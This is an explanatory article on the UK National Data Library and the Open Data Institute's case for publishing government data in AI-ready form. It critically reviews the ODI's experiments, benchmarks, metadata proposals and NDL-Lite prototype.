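# The Open Data Institute's advocacy for a UK National Data Library

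## The National Data Library and the ODI's part in the debate

The National Data Library (NDL) is a UK government programme to make the data that public bodies hold easier to find and use. In June 2026 the government also gave the name to data.gov.uk, its portal for open data (data that anyone may use and republish), which dates from 2010. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit body in London, has argued since August 2024 that the government should build the library so that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can use its data, and that the public should help decide who gets access. This advice was hard to judge for about two years because almost nobody could say what the library was.

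### What Labour promised

Labour gave the library one sentence in its 2024 general election manifesto, promising to create it to "bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services", with strong safeguards and a benefit for the whole public. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had announced the plan at London Tech Week about three weeks before the vote. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* quotes him complaining that researchers waited too long for data and promising secure access for "accredited researchers and innovators".

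Before the ODI took up the idea, the centre-right think tank Onward had proposed a "British Library for Data", a single secure platform of anonymised records from across the public services that start-ups and scientists could use to build AI models. According to City AM's *Calls for a ‘British Library’ of the public’s data grow*, Onward wanted to begin with health service data and later add tax, benefits, crime and immigration. It thought an existing £90 million fund for research on government records could pay for the library. City AM pointed out that the American programme Onward took as a model was expected to receive $800 million a year.

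Labour kept roughly the same name, but its sentence about research programmes and public services did not commit it to Onward's design, and other people had different designs in mind. Emma Gordon directs Administrative Data Research UK, a partnership that prepares government records for academics, and she wanted researchers to get access more quickly. In *The new UK Government wants a National Data Library*, Gordon (2024) described linked datasets, with identities removed, kept permanently ready in trusted research environments. These are secure computing systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. Under the older practice, which she called "create and destroy", researchers first had to work with the data's owners to assemble each dataset.

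In London, the mayor's chief digital officer, Theo Blackwell, was planning something closer to a catalogue. The newsletter writer James O'Malley, in *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)*, gave the example of someone searching for the number of rough sleepers on Oxford Street. They would not need to know whether the transport authority, Westminster Council or a charity held the figure, because one directory would cover all of them. This arrangement is usually called federation. Each organisation keeps and manages its own data, and shared standards connect the datasets, so nobody has to copy everything to one place.

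In a 2024 survey of the proposals, the ODI reported that Gavin Freeguard, a policy specialist who advises it, imagined a body with a "catalysing and coordinating role". In the Bennett Institute's *What the National Data Library should look like* (2025), the Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre and two colleagues directly criticised the idea of a central store. They argued that large "black boxes" of data about every citizen, run by one organisation out of public view, had already failed. They wanted small teams instead, each running one service that the government could replace if it went wrong.

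These are different projects and would have different costs. A store for training AI needs bulk copies of records and very good privacy protection. A catalogue needs only accurate descriptions, while a coordinating body needs some authority over departments to be of much use. By April 2025 The Entrepreneurs Network had counted at least 18 outside reports and blog posts on the library and 29 references to it in Parliament, but there was no official plan for building it. O'Malley had spent a couple of months asking well-placed people what the library would be, and most could not say.

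### From the Action Plan to a website

Ministers kept adding to what the library would do. Kyle told the Commons in September 2024 that it would include "a library and exchange service". UKAuthority's *DSIT confirms work on National Data Library* quoted a document accompanying that autumn's Budget, which promised researchers and businesses access to public data for purposes "including AI". In January 2025 the library became part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 50-point programme based on recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. In June 2025 the government announced over £100 million for the programme.

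The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then ran a discovery phase. It had already commissioned focus groups on public attitudes, and in November 2025, according to the OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026), the firm esynergy won a £650,000 contract to draw up a blueprint for a federated design. DSIT reported the end of this phase on 26 January 2026 in a progress update, *National Data Library* (2026). It announced guidelines for making government datasets ready for AI and five trial projects, which it called kickstarters. One would test whether AI tools that advise small businesses could use legal data from the National Archives. DSIT also said that officials had reviewed and considered reports by the ODI, the consultancy Public Digital, the Startup Coalition, the Tony Blair Institute and the Wellcome Trust, but it did not record which of the ODI's proposals,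 if any, they had accepted.

The government launched the National Data Library on 5 June 2026 and renamed data.gov.uk the same day. Its press release, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, was mostly about a project with councils in Leeds, London and the Liverpool area to connect records on young children. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that the library was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". The library held no personal data and had no technical connection with the children's project.

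The press release for the library's launch is dated 4 June 2026, and Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) covered the launch a week later. A GOV.UK page on the library's advisers, *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026), mistakenly puts the launch in June 2025, perhaps because the funding was announced that month.

### The service in late 2026

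The website has two parts, curated collections and a directory. The collections are pages on themes such as transport or the environment, each explaining what some widely used data cover, who publishes them and how to get them. The directory is the old data.gov.uk listing. In a written answer of 19 October 2026, which the UK Parliament published as *Research*, the minister Stephanie Peacock said the website had over 80 new collection pages and over 46,000 other datasets in the directory.

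Nearly all of the data sit on other organisations' websites. The directory holds metadata, which is information about a dataset, such as its title, publisher, date and licence and the meaning of its columns. Programs called harvesters automatically copy about 80% of the listings from other sites. Two members of the team that runs the service, Lanman and Panayotova (2026), concede in *The National Data Library* that the present harvesters cannot accurately convey details such as when a publisher created or updated a dataset. It may therefore be difficult for a person or a piece of software to tell which of two versions of a table is newer.

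The team began by repairing broken links. In June 2026 it tested 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets and found possible errors in 89,217. About half of these were clear failures, such as pages that no longer existed. The rest needed checking by other means because some sites block automated requests. After consulting publishers, the team removed 60,818 links and fixed others, which reduced the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. Dead links had been users' most common complaint, so this is a real improvement, though much of it came from removing links. In many cases the data had gone for good because a council or hospital trust had merged or a hosting company had closed.

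Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long the typical applicant waited. Peacock could not supply these figures. She replied that most of the data need no approval, and that where a licence is necessary the site directs people to the publisher. That is a good answer for an open catalogue, but Kyle's original complaint was about researchers stuck in queues for data that are not open, and the website gives them no new way to get those data.

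Some of this may change. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), which the team updated in October, groups plans by how soon they might happen. The team is now working on a new search function and redesigned harvesters. Next, it wants to make APIs, the interfaces through which software requests data directly, easier to find, because its research found that users want them but have trouble finding them. The "Later" section lists help with data beyond open data, richer metadata, connections with other data services, and "AI features", which the team does not explain. The team describes everything in that section as an aim, not a confirmed commitment.

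Another list sets out what the team will not do for now. It will not host data, replace departments' own data services or provide tools for data exchange, which rules out the exchange service that Kyle described in 2024. Nor will it require public bodies to publish data or follow common standards. O'Malley had asked Murray, the minister, whether the library's staff would have any power over reluctant departments, and Murray answered that it was "more carrot than stick". O'Malley thought this was the launch's biggest missed opportunity. He argued that the Government Digital Service, which runs the website, succeeded with GOV.UK in the early 2010s because it could veto digital spending anywhere in government.

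For the ODI's purposes, the lack of power over publishers probably matters more than the vagueness about AI features. A team that holds no data and sets no binding standards can describe a badly organised dataset, but must persuade the publisher to reorganise it.

The library has also changed departments. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI strategy and public sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and noted in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the minister for AI now works across two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service.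 Anyone who wants a library built for AI now has to convince people in separate parts of government.

### The Open Data Institute

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in 2012. The government provided much of its early funding, £2 million a year for five years, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton leads the world on emerging open data industry* (2012). The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network gave $750,000. Since 2017, grants and commercial revenue have covered running costs of around £6 million a year, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Open Data Institute*. The ODI describes itself as independent of government and non-partisan, though some of its grants come from government bodies. It is linked to data.gov.uk through Berners-Lee, who co-founded the portal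 two years before the institute.

The terms "data stewardship" and "AI-ready data" recur in the ODI's work. Data stewardship means collecting, maintaining and sharing data, and deciding who may use it, for what purpose and for whose benefit. The ODI has worked on stewardship since 2020 and regards many of the choices about the library as stewardship questions. AI-ready data is data whose content, metadata and means of access let an AI system find, interpret and use it with little manual repair. If a spreadsheet has cryptic column headings, for example, a statistician can ask the department what they mean, but an AI system may have only the headings to go on.

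The institute's main interventions on the library have been these:

- 2024: experiments with language models and government data
- October 2024: an article by its policy director, Thwaites (2024), in *Data ready from day one*
- February 2025: a published reply to the Tony Blair Institute's report on the library
- 2025: a white paper, with Elena Simperl of King's College London as lead author
- March 2026: NDL-Lite, a working prototype

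It is hard to establish how much the ODI's advocacy influenced the library. The library's links-only design is federated, as the ODI wanted, but data.gov.uk mostly worked by linking long before the ODI made its case. In September 2025, DSIT set up an expert advisory group chaired by the Government Chief Data Officer and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition. Hallas, who had welcomed Onward's proposal before the election, and Goldacre are among the eleven outside members on the published list, but none of the eleven is listed with an ODI affiliation. The group could only advise, and it closed in September 2026, three months after the launch.

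The ODI also stands to gain, because it sells training and consultancy to organisations that want to manage data better. A government drive to make every department's data AI-ready would create a lot of that work. In September 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that promotes open technology, announced that the ODI would produce a toolkit to help governments assess their readiness for AI.

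Its other interest is Solid, an open standard that lets people store their personal data in a place they control and give each application separate permission to use it. In October 2024, Berners-Lee handed responsibility for organising the Solid community to the ODI (Berners-Lee, 2024). He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Inrupt, which sells software based on Solid (Inrupt, 2024). This has little bearing on the library at present, since the library lists no personal data. It would have more if the government took up an idea that Murray mentioned to O'Malley on launch day, which was to bring together the records that public bodies hold on each person for that person's benefit.

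## Why the ODI wants public data prepared for AI

The ODI argues that the government should publish data in forms that AI systems can use, because people have begun to look things up with AI. Someone who once rang an advice line or searched GOV.UK, the government's main website, to find out about a benefit may now ask a chatbot, and a researcher may ask one to find a dataset. The answer can only be as good as the data that the AI system learned from or can reach. The government holds authoritative data, but much of it is hard for software to use, and the system then draws on a worse source or produces a fabricated answer. The ODI first made this argument to the government in August 2024, in evidence for what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

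Simperl (2026), the ODI's director of research, said in a Bristol seminar, *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI*, that 73% of people in the UK had used AI in daily life in the past month. She gave no source for the figure on her slides, and it covers every use of AI, not just questions about government. Few people would dispute that the use of AI has spread. More support is needed for the claims that official data improves AI answers and that the data's present form keeps AI systems from using it. The ODI's main evidence for both comes from two experiments in 2024.

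### The 2024 experiments

AI companies seldom disclose their training data, so Majithia and Simperl (2024), in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, looked for indirect signs that it includes government data. The cleanest test would be to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, twice, with and without the government's web pages, but that would cost far too much. They instead used machine unlearning, which is roughly training in reverse. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Unlearning raises the loss on the text the model should forget, while keeping it about level on other text.

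Majithia and Simperl tested unlearning on five small models: two versions each of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2B, and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. The text to forget came from about 20 government pages, mostly on Universal Credit (the main benefit for people of working age), Child Benefit and disability benefits for children. The text to preserve came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law. Each model answered 18 questions on the forgotten topics and a control question about welfare in the United States, both before and after unlearning. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand against the government's text, counting wrong facts, missing facts and additions, including those that were true but irrelevant.

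After unlearning, the models made 42.6% more of these knowledge errors on average than before. At that rate, a model that had made 50 errors before unlearning would make about 71 afterwards.

In one question, an imaginary single parent on a low income asked how Child Benefit would affect her other benefits. Before unlearning, Llama's answer was that her Universal Credit would fall by the amount of her Child Benefit, and Majithia and Simperl marked this as correct. Afterwards, its answer was that certain income-based benefits might affect her Child Benefit, which they marked as an error because those benefits do not change the Child Benefit rate. Their marking of the first answer is doubtful because Child Benefit does not normally count as income for Universal Credit.

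The damage varied a lot by topic. The models handled questions about mental health support for veterans and reservists as well as before, but did much worse on questions about how benefits interact. For each question, Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government results on Google could answer it. The models' performance tended to fall further when fewer of those results could. Government pages therefore seem to matter most where few other sites explain the rules.

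The researchers asked the models for figures from five data.gov.uk datasets on smoke alarm ownership, police stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths from air pollution in London, and farm input prices. They tested two versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen: a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version. They gave the base models the opening of a sentence or table in four wordings, each with zero, one or five earlier figures as a hint, and asked the chat models a plain question. Five of the 195 queries (2.6%) succeeded, all on smoke alarms. In three of the five, the prompt had listed five earlier figures, so the model may have been guessing from the trend.

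Majithia and Simperl concluded that "data.gov.uk is not a data provider for AI", but their experiment is too weak to support such a firm conclusion. The chat models declined to answer 13 of the 15 questions, and the researchers warn that a refusal does not show that a model lacks the data. They also asked for two well-known figures as controls, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population. Qwen never produced either figure, and Gemma never produced the population. If a model cannot recall the Bank's interest rate, its failure to give rail injury figures is little evidence that they were missing from its training data.

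In a February 2025 *Computer Weekly* article, the ODI added that Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, held 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk as of April 2024. It blamed the way the government publishes data for the contrast between this number and the five successes. That is partly fair, because crawlers often miss downloadable files. But data.gov.uk is mainly a directory of links, so an archive could hold all 13,556 pages without any figures on rail injuries. The ODI's *Invest 2035*, a response to a consultation on industrial strategy, refers to "testing more than 13.5K pages", which makes the research sound much bigger than a recall test on five datasets.

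The unlearning result has a different weakness, because unlearning only approximates a model that never saw the pages. It can leave traces of them or damage what the model learned about benefits from charities and newspapers, and a single control question about American welfare would not reveal that. Making the models forget a similar amount of text from, say, Citizens Advice would have helped. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 42.6% is specific to government pages.

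Even at face value, the result suggests that the models had already absorbed GOV.UK's plainly written pages without any special preparation. This supports the claim that official information matters, but not the claim that its form is a problem. The Open Data Institute's *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* nevertheless explained the mistakes of ChatGPT and Gemini by saying that "government data is often not published in formats that make it AI-ready". Neither experiment tested ChatGPT or Gemini or compared the same data in two formats.

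### Chatbots in 2026

A model's recall of its training data also matters less than it did in 2024, because AI systems now routinely search the web and use other software while answering. A model that was not trained on the rail injury figures can retrieve them.

The ODI's later study of chatbots was much larger but still tested their memory. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They asked seven models 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models a sample of 500. Software split each answer into claims, and another model checked each claim against the reference answer. The score, which is 1 for a perfect answer, is 2PR/(P+R). P is the share of claims that the reference supports, and R, capped at 1, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in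 the reference.

Without example answers to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 (Kimi K2) and 0.87 (Claude 4.5 Haiku). Every model's median was higher than its mean, because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. Models almost never declined to answer. The ODI's examples of bad answers include one from Llama 3.1 8B that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, and one from Qwen3-32B that a pregnant woman could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It is uncertain how far such mistakes mislead people. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found little sign that AI models were driving belief in misinformation, but that work concerned politics, and a person may act on a single wrong answer about a benefit.

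The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained, yet that short reference must have supported at least 86% of the claims in an answer with the model's median score of 0.92. Either the model often repeated itself or the checking model, a small version of Llama, was lenient. But Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the Llama model's verdicts with human ones and found close agreement.

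Majithia and colleagues also gave the models three example answers to imitate. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six became less accurate. The ODI took this to mean that models were drawing on the wider web instead of official sources, and said the remedy "starts with making these sources AI-ready". The study cannot support that conclusion, because nobody traced where the claims came from, and the official source was GOV.UK, which the models had apparently absorbed well in 2024. The researchers left tests of chatbots with web search to future work, which would be more relevant to the ODI's argument.

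### Finding data for research

The ODI argues that Britain has plenty of useful data but that scientists struggle to find and combine it. Its *How an AI ready National Data Library would help UK science* gives health, crime, education and finance as examples. The ODI's best success story is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a talk, *Governments as data providers for AI*, Majithia said AlphaFold was possible because protein databases were already AI-ready. ai@cam's *Access to data for research*, which collects case studies from Cambridge research groups, also starts with protein folding. The comparison is slightly generous to a government catalogue, since biologists built those databases around a few kinds of data that they all needed.

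*Keywords are not always the key* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2025), a study that Simperl co-wrote, provides better evidence on how hard it is to find datasets. It examined London's open data portal, where 92% of the 1,263 datasets had a description, but only 82% had a valid download link and 61% had keywords. The researchers then took 255 datasets with machine-readable tables, had an AI model write three search queries for each, and measured how often a search engine ranked the right dataset first. It did so 73% of the time with the publishers' descriptions, 89% with descriptions that a language model had written from the title, column headings and sample rows, and 29% with keywords alone.

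Part of the gain from AI-written descriptions may come from how the test was designed. The models that wrote the queries and the descriptions had both seen each dataset's title, but the search engine could not use the titles. The new descriptions probably repeated words from the titles more often than the publishers' did. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that real users' queries are messier than theirs and that a small collection may inflate the scores.

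If the gain holds up, it slightly changes the ODI's argument, because the library's own staff could generate many of the missing descriptions without waiting for publishers. But Simperl reported that in a later test on European datasets, giving a model the column names as well as the title often made its descriptions worse. A model also cannot describe what the file leaves out, such as how a department collected the figures.

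Simperl's slides contain the finding that best fits present AI systems. Her group tested dataset search on about 7,000 datasets from the European portal. Relying on a model's memory did not work, and models that first searched a catalogue did better, "provided good metadata", though she called the task an open challenge. This finding supports the ODI's case better than the recall experiment does, because it concerns what an AI system can find when it searches. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl describes a similar problem with the ODI's own prototype library, whose AI agents bypassed official datasets for less reliable websites.

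Researchers elsewhere report the same obstacles. *PublicAgent* (2025) identifies inconsistent metadata and incompatible interfaces across portals, and *A Reference Architecture for Agentic Hybrid Retrieval in Dataset Search* (2026) attributes poor search results to terse titles and incomplete descriptions. Both propose software to work around these problems. PublicAgent opens a file, reads its columns and first rows, and writes fuller metadata for its own use. *OGD4All* (2026) describes a system that breaks a question into as many as three searches, selects the relevant datasets and analyses them, or stops if none fits. Untidy data should become less of an obstacle as such agents improve, but each agent still has to repeat, with some risk of error, work that the publisher could do once.

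### A trial with legal data

The government has begun to test a more direct route. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An organisation's MCP server gives an AI assistant a list of operations, such as searching a catalogue or fetching a document. When a user asks a question, the assistant can request one of these operations and base its answer on the material the server returns, instead of on what it learned in training. Sweden's national archives, Riksarkivet, opened such a server in 2026. Its *Test our new AI integration* invites researchers to use ChatGPT or Claude to search the archives' collections, including court records from the 1600s.

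The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) describes a similar trial with legislation and case law held by the UK's National Archives. The service and two other departments brought together 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers for a hackathon. The service reported "early evidence" that MCP significantly improved the quality of AI outputs, but it published no figures and did not explain how quality was judged. The National Archives was also an easy case, since its data were already close to AI-ready and its staff knew them well. The trial offers some support for giving AI systems direct access to good data. To learn how much preparation matters, the service would also have to connect a badly kept dataset.

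The service warned public bodies against investing too much in technical solutions that large technology companies may soon overtake, a lesson the ODI might find less welcome. It thought the government's best opportunity was to develop ways of checking AI outputs. The ODI also wants more checking, and its chatbot benchmark is an early attempt at it.

### Competition and the ODI's policies

In its 2024 white paper, the ODI also called for wide access to good data so that the AI market would be diverse and competitive, according to Startups Magazine's *Fundamental issues like a shortage of high-quality data threaten the AI boom*. Simperl later warned that without usable and equally available government data, British start-ups and universities would lose out to large American and Chinese organisations.

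This is plausible, but the ODI gives reasons for it and no measurements. Anyone can already download open data. A large company can pay engineers to clean it and a start-up often cannot, so cleaner data should help the start-up more in proportion to its size. The large company would still get the same data, and it has more computing power and customers to help it exploit that data. AI may also be narrowing the gap in their ability to clean data, since the ODI itself noted in its August 2024 evidence that AI can do basic cleaning and translate between formats.

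Several of the ODI's recommendations follow fairly directly from its research. It asked the government to make open data AI-ready, to invest in benchmarks, and to revise its reuse policies and its robots.txt files, which set out which pages crawlers may copy. Its larger proposals rest more on general argument. The main one is a ten-year National Data Infrastructure Roadmap, a plan for shared standards, AI-ready datasets and technologies that protect privacy. In its response on industrial strategy, the ODI wanted ministers to treat data infrastructure as a growth sector. A long plan makes sense for standards and routine maintenance, which governments tend to neglect between announcements, but less sense for particular AI tools, which change quickly.

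In its February 2025 article, the ODI also suggested tax incentives for companies that share their data, a requirement for publicly funded projects to open theirs where appropriate, and possibly a levy on AI-generated content to pay for trusted sources of information. It mentioned the levy only briefly, without giving a rate or a method of collection. Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright* proposes in more detail a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information, with the proceeds going to creators, public service media, cultural institutions and public AI projects. This levy would probably be easier to run, because a tax authority can identify the company that sells an AI system more easily than it can tell which text a machine wrote. A levy on content could also fall on the start-ups that the ODI wants to help, unless the government exempted them.

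## The proposed design and the 2026 prototype

The ODI set out its design in a January 2025 white paper, which answered a call for ideas from two research funders, the Wellcome Trust and the Economic and Social Research Council. It argued that most of the parts already existed and that the government should join them together instead of building new ones. The paper covers technology and governance but not the library's legal form or finances, and it gives no cost estimate. About a year later, the ODI built a small version, NDL-Lite, from open government data, which tested the data processing and search in practice.

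### From deposit to description

Public bodies would deposit datasets in the library. The white paper recommends federation for privacy-sensitive data, so departments would presumably deposit open data and keep confidential records where they are.

The ODI wanted AI to do much of the routine repair of data that might arrive in poor condition. A language model could find duplicate records, fill in missing values, convert files between formats and match vocabularies, the different terms that organisations use for the same thing. For example, one council might count "violent crime" and another "violence against the person". A model may suggest that these categories are the same, but if only one includes robbery, adding the columns gives a wrong total that looks normal. The white paper describes this matching as semi-automatic, which leaves room for a person to check it. It also lists as an advantage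 that people could use these services without expert knowledge of statistics, but those people are the least likely to notice a false match.

Filling in missing values carries a similar risk. One method in the paper replaces a missing value with the average of the others, which is often acceptable when training a model but puts an invented figure beside real ones in official statistics. The library would have to keep the original file and mark every replacement.

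The next step is to describe each dataset. For catalogue entries, the ODI recommended the Data Catalogue Vocabulary (DCAT), a web standard with labelled fields for details such as a dataset's title, description, licence and publisher. If every catalogue uses the same labels, one search can cover them all. But data.gov.uk already used DCAT when the ODI recommended it, and many of its listings were still poor. DCAT includes a title field but doesn't prevent publishers from entering a title as vague as "Crime".

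For machine learning the ODI preferred Croissant, a more detailed format that tells software how to load a dataset as well as what it is. MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, maintains it, and Google Dataset Search and the data-sharing sites Hugging Face and Kaggle have adopted it. Croissant has four layers. Take an imaginary council, Northbridge, that has published a spreadsheet called "Crime" with columns headed "area", "per", "type" and "n". A Croissant description might contain the following:

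| Layer | What it records | Entry for the Northbridge file |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Name, origin and licence | "Offences recorded by police in Northbridge, by ward and month, 2024"; the council; Open Government Licence |
| Resources | The files | One CSV file (a plain-text table) and its web address |
| Structure | How the contents are arranged | One row for each ward, month and type of offence; "per" is a date and "n" a whole number |
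| Semantics | What the columns mean | "n" counts offences that police recorded, not convictions; "area" is a standard ward code |

Software looking for national figures could now rule the file out without opening it, and software comparing neighbourhoods could use the ward codes to join the file to population data. If another council defined offences differently, Croissant would make the mismatch with Northbridge's figures easier to see, but it would not make the two sets of figures comparable. The mismatch would be easier to see only if both councils completed the semantics layer, which takes the most knowledge of the data and is probably the one a busy official would skip.

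The ODI co-wrote version 1.1 of Croissant, which lets publishers record a dataset's full history and attach usage rules that software can enforce. The ODI is therefore not a neutral judge of Croissant, although the format is open and the ODI doesn't profit from it directly.

### Checks, hosted models and release

Because a publisher's description may be wrong or years old, the ODI also wanted software to examine the data directly. The software would calculate how values are distributed, flag outliers, look for groups that the data underrepresent, and add the results to the metadata. In the Northbridge file, it might find that one ward has no figures for three months. It could not determine whether no crimes took place or the police sent no return, so a researcher would have to ask the council. The white paper therefore proposes that users report such problems in a standard, machine-readable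 form, so that the library's staff can count them and see which datasets most need repair.

The library would also run benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They might measure how well a model combines government datasets, or how much those datasets help researchers. The ODI wanted the library to have a sandbox, a contained setting for experiments, where it would host a few models trained on its data and test them constantly. Staff could then find out whether training on a particular dataset led to harmful results. Dashboards would show decision-makers how much of the library was AI-ready, and would explain the hosted models' "internal states" to researchers in real time.

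The hosted models are the least convincing part of the design. Explaining what happens inside a model as it runs is a research problem that the leading AI companies have not solved, whereas a dashboard that counts broken links and missing licences is fairly simple to build. Training and running models is also expensive, and outside models would soon be better than the library's own. A fault found in a small hosted model might not appear in the much larger models that most people use.

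The library would provide data as complete downloads, through APIs, directly into analysis software, or as part of a hosted model. In support of APIs, the ODI (2025) pointed to data on NHS prescriptions in England, which had 6.3 million API calls and 300,000 manual downloads in 2023. These figures show that the API gets plenty of use, but they aren't really comparable, since a program may make thousands of calls to collect what one download contains.

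### Where to start and what counts as ready

The ODI wanted an early version with only the core functions, so that researchers could try it and give feedback. It proposed to begin with three collections:

- public open data, such as the datasets on data.gov.uk
- data in federated trusted research environments (TREs), such as NHS Digital's
- cultural heritage data, such as the holdings of the National Archives and museum catalogues

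According to the white paper, all three were "fairly well-structured" and needed no major changes in governance or technology. The ODI chose them partly because they differ so much, which makes them a good test of common standards but a less obvious choice for a quick first version. A museum catalogue needs almost no access control, while patient records need a great deal. The heritage suggestion has held up best so far, at least for the National Archives' legal data, which the Government Digital Service found close to AI-ready in 2026.

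In spring 2025 the ODI turned its idea of AI-ready data into a framework of criteria for publishers. The ODI based it on a literature review, interviews with experts and its own staff's experience. The first version had three parts:

- The dataset should follow recognised standards, use terms consistently, protect people's identities and come in a suitable format. Majithia ranked Parquet above CSV and CSV above Excel. Parquet files record what type of data each column holds, so a program has less guessing to do.
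- The metadata should be machine-readable and explain the data's origin, legal status and known biases.
- The infrastructure should include a usable portal, an API and version control, so that a researcher can find the exact version behind an earlier result.

After further research that autumn, the ODI added governance criteria to the framework. Publishers should name the people responsible for a dataset, give a point of contact, explain how to get access and how long it takes, and write their policies in a form software can carry out. The ODI debated whether the framework should also define responsible use, but limited it to what users need to know to work with the data. A dataset can therefore meet every criterion and still be used in ways the public would reject.

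The ODI then assessed ten open datasets against the framework, including AlphaFold's database of protein structures and a British aerial survey of the landscape. Only one, a large collection of text called CommonCorpus, used a modern metadata standard such as Croissant. Some had no API, many did not document their uncertainty, and full version control was rare. The ODI took this as a sign that much work remained. But it had chosen all ten from its own collection of open data that people had used successfully, so the results also show that data can be very useful to AI without Croissant. The ODI also cited a study in which well-documented datasets had more downloads. That may be partly because publishers document datasets more carefully when they are already popular.

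The framework is the clearest case of the ODI influencing the government's programme. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) sets out four "pillars": technical optimisation, data and metadata quality, organisation, and legal and ethical compliance. The document says these are based on the ODI's framework. An appendix summarises interviews with the ODI and other organisations. The ODI listed common obstacles, including formats meant for reports, sparse metadata, missing APIs and weak version control, and traced many of them to how public bodies buy their systems.

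The guidelines are advice, and departments may ignore them. According to the guidelines, no universal checklist can establish whether data are ready, because the answer depends on the use. Detecting fraud requires detailed records, for example, while a published report may need only totals. The ODI made a similar point in its interview when it distinguished between information retrieval, traditional machine learning and generative AI. Publishers who treat the framework as a checklist could spend a lot of money preparing data in forms that nobody needs.

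### How NDL-Lite works

Simperl describes NDL-Lite as holding 38GB of data in over 100,000 files from six public-sector sources, including data.gov.uk and the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The average file is therefore under 400 kilobytes. Sim reports in *UK’s National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial* that processing took four months. Sim refers to 100,000 "datasets", as does Horton (2026) in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI*, but "files" is more plausible because one dataset often contains several files and the government's whole directory lists only about 46,000 datasets.

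The ODI's *NDL Core Data Pipeline* describes how the software collects the raw data, cleans and restructures them, and turns them into vectors for searching. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search for "burglary" can find a table about break-ins even if the table doesn't contain that word.

In the search code that the ODI published, a small language model converts each query into a vector, q. The database compares q with each record's vector, d, by cosine similarity, which is (q · d) / (|q| |d|). The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

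The real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The query "crime statistics" is (0.8, 0.6), a table of recorded offences is (0.6, 0.8) and a bus timetable is (0.6, −0.8). All three have a length of 1. The offences table scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the timetable scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the offences table ranks first.

By default, the service returns the five nearest records with their metadata, the first 100 characters of any text, and links to download the files. The ODI's client software supports the Model Context Protocol, so an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search and code) can also search the library, download a file and write a program to analyse it.

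This search ranks records by similarity alone, so an old table can easily rank above a current one. The code does not filter records by date, area or publisher, and it sets no minimum score, so a user gets five records even if none is relevant. Simperl's research group has built a more elaborate system, OpenDORA, which rewrites the user's query and reorders the results before a language model answers. In her Bristol slides, Simperl reported that its recall, the share of relevant datasets that a search finds, was 24% to 153% higher than that of the portals' own search engines. This suggests that better search can help users find much more relevant data even before anyone improves the data itself.

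NDL-Lite is also a central copy of the data rather than a federation of separate sources. Copying was reasonable for open data, but it means the prototype is little help with the harder job of connecting records that have to stay where they are.

### What the ODI found

In Simperl's best example, an agent combined official data on electric vehicle charging points with Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. In under a minute it produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. She does not say whether anyone checked the report for accuracy. She also does not say how the same agent would have done with an ordinary web search, so the example shows that the prototype works but not how much it improves on web search.

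The prototype worked poorly with crime data. A search returned datasets that looked relevant, but many were releases by individual local authorities, which Horton reports could not be combined because they followed no shared standard. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. The ODI could not get the newer version through the ONS's API, so it could not properly include it. It was therefore hard to answer the fairly basic question of whether recorded crimes led to charges or convictions.

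The ONS's economic statistics were much easier to use. They were up to date, clean and consistent, and their clear titles made them easy to find, although they had no metadata attached. This is awkward for the ODI because Majithia, in presenting its framework, calls metadata arguably the most important part. It suggests that a publisher with little money should start with clear titles and consistent tables, and add Croissant metadata later.

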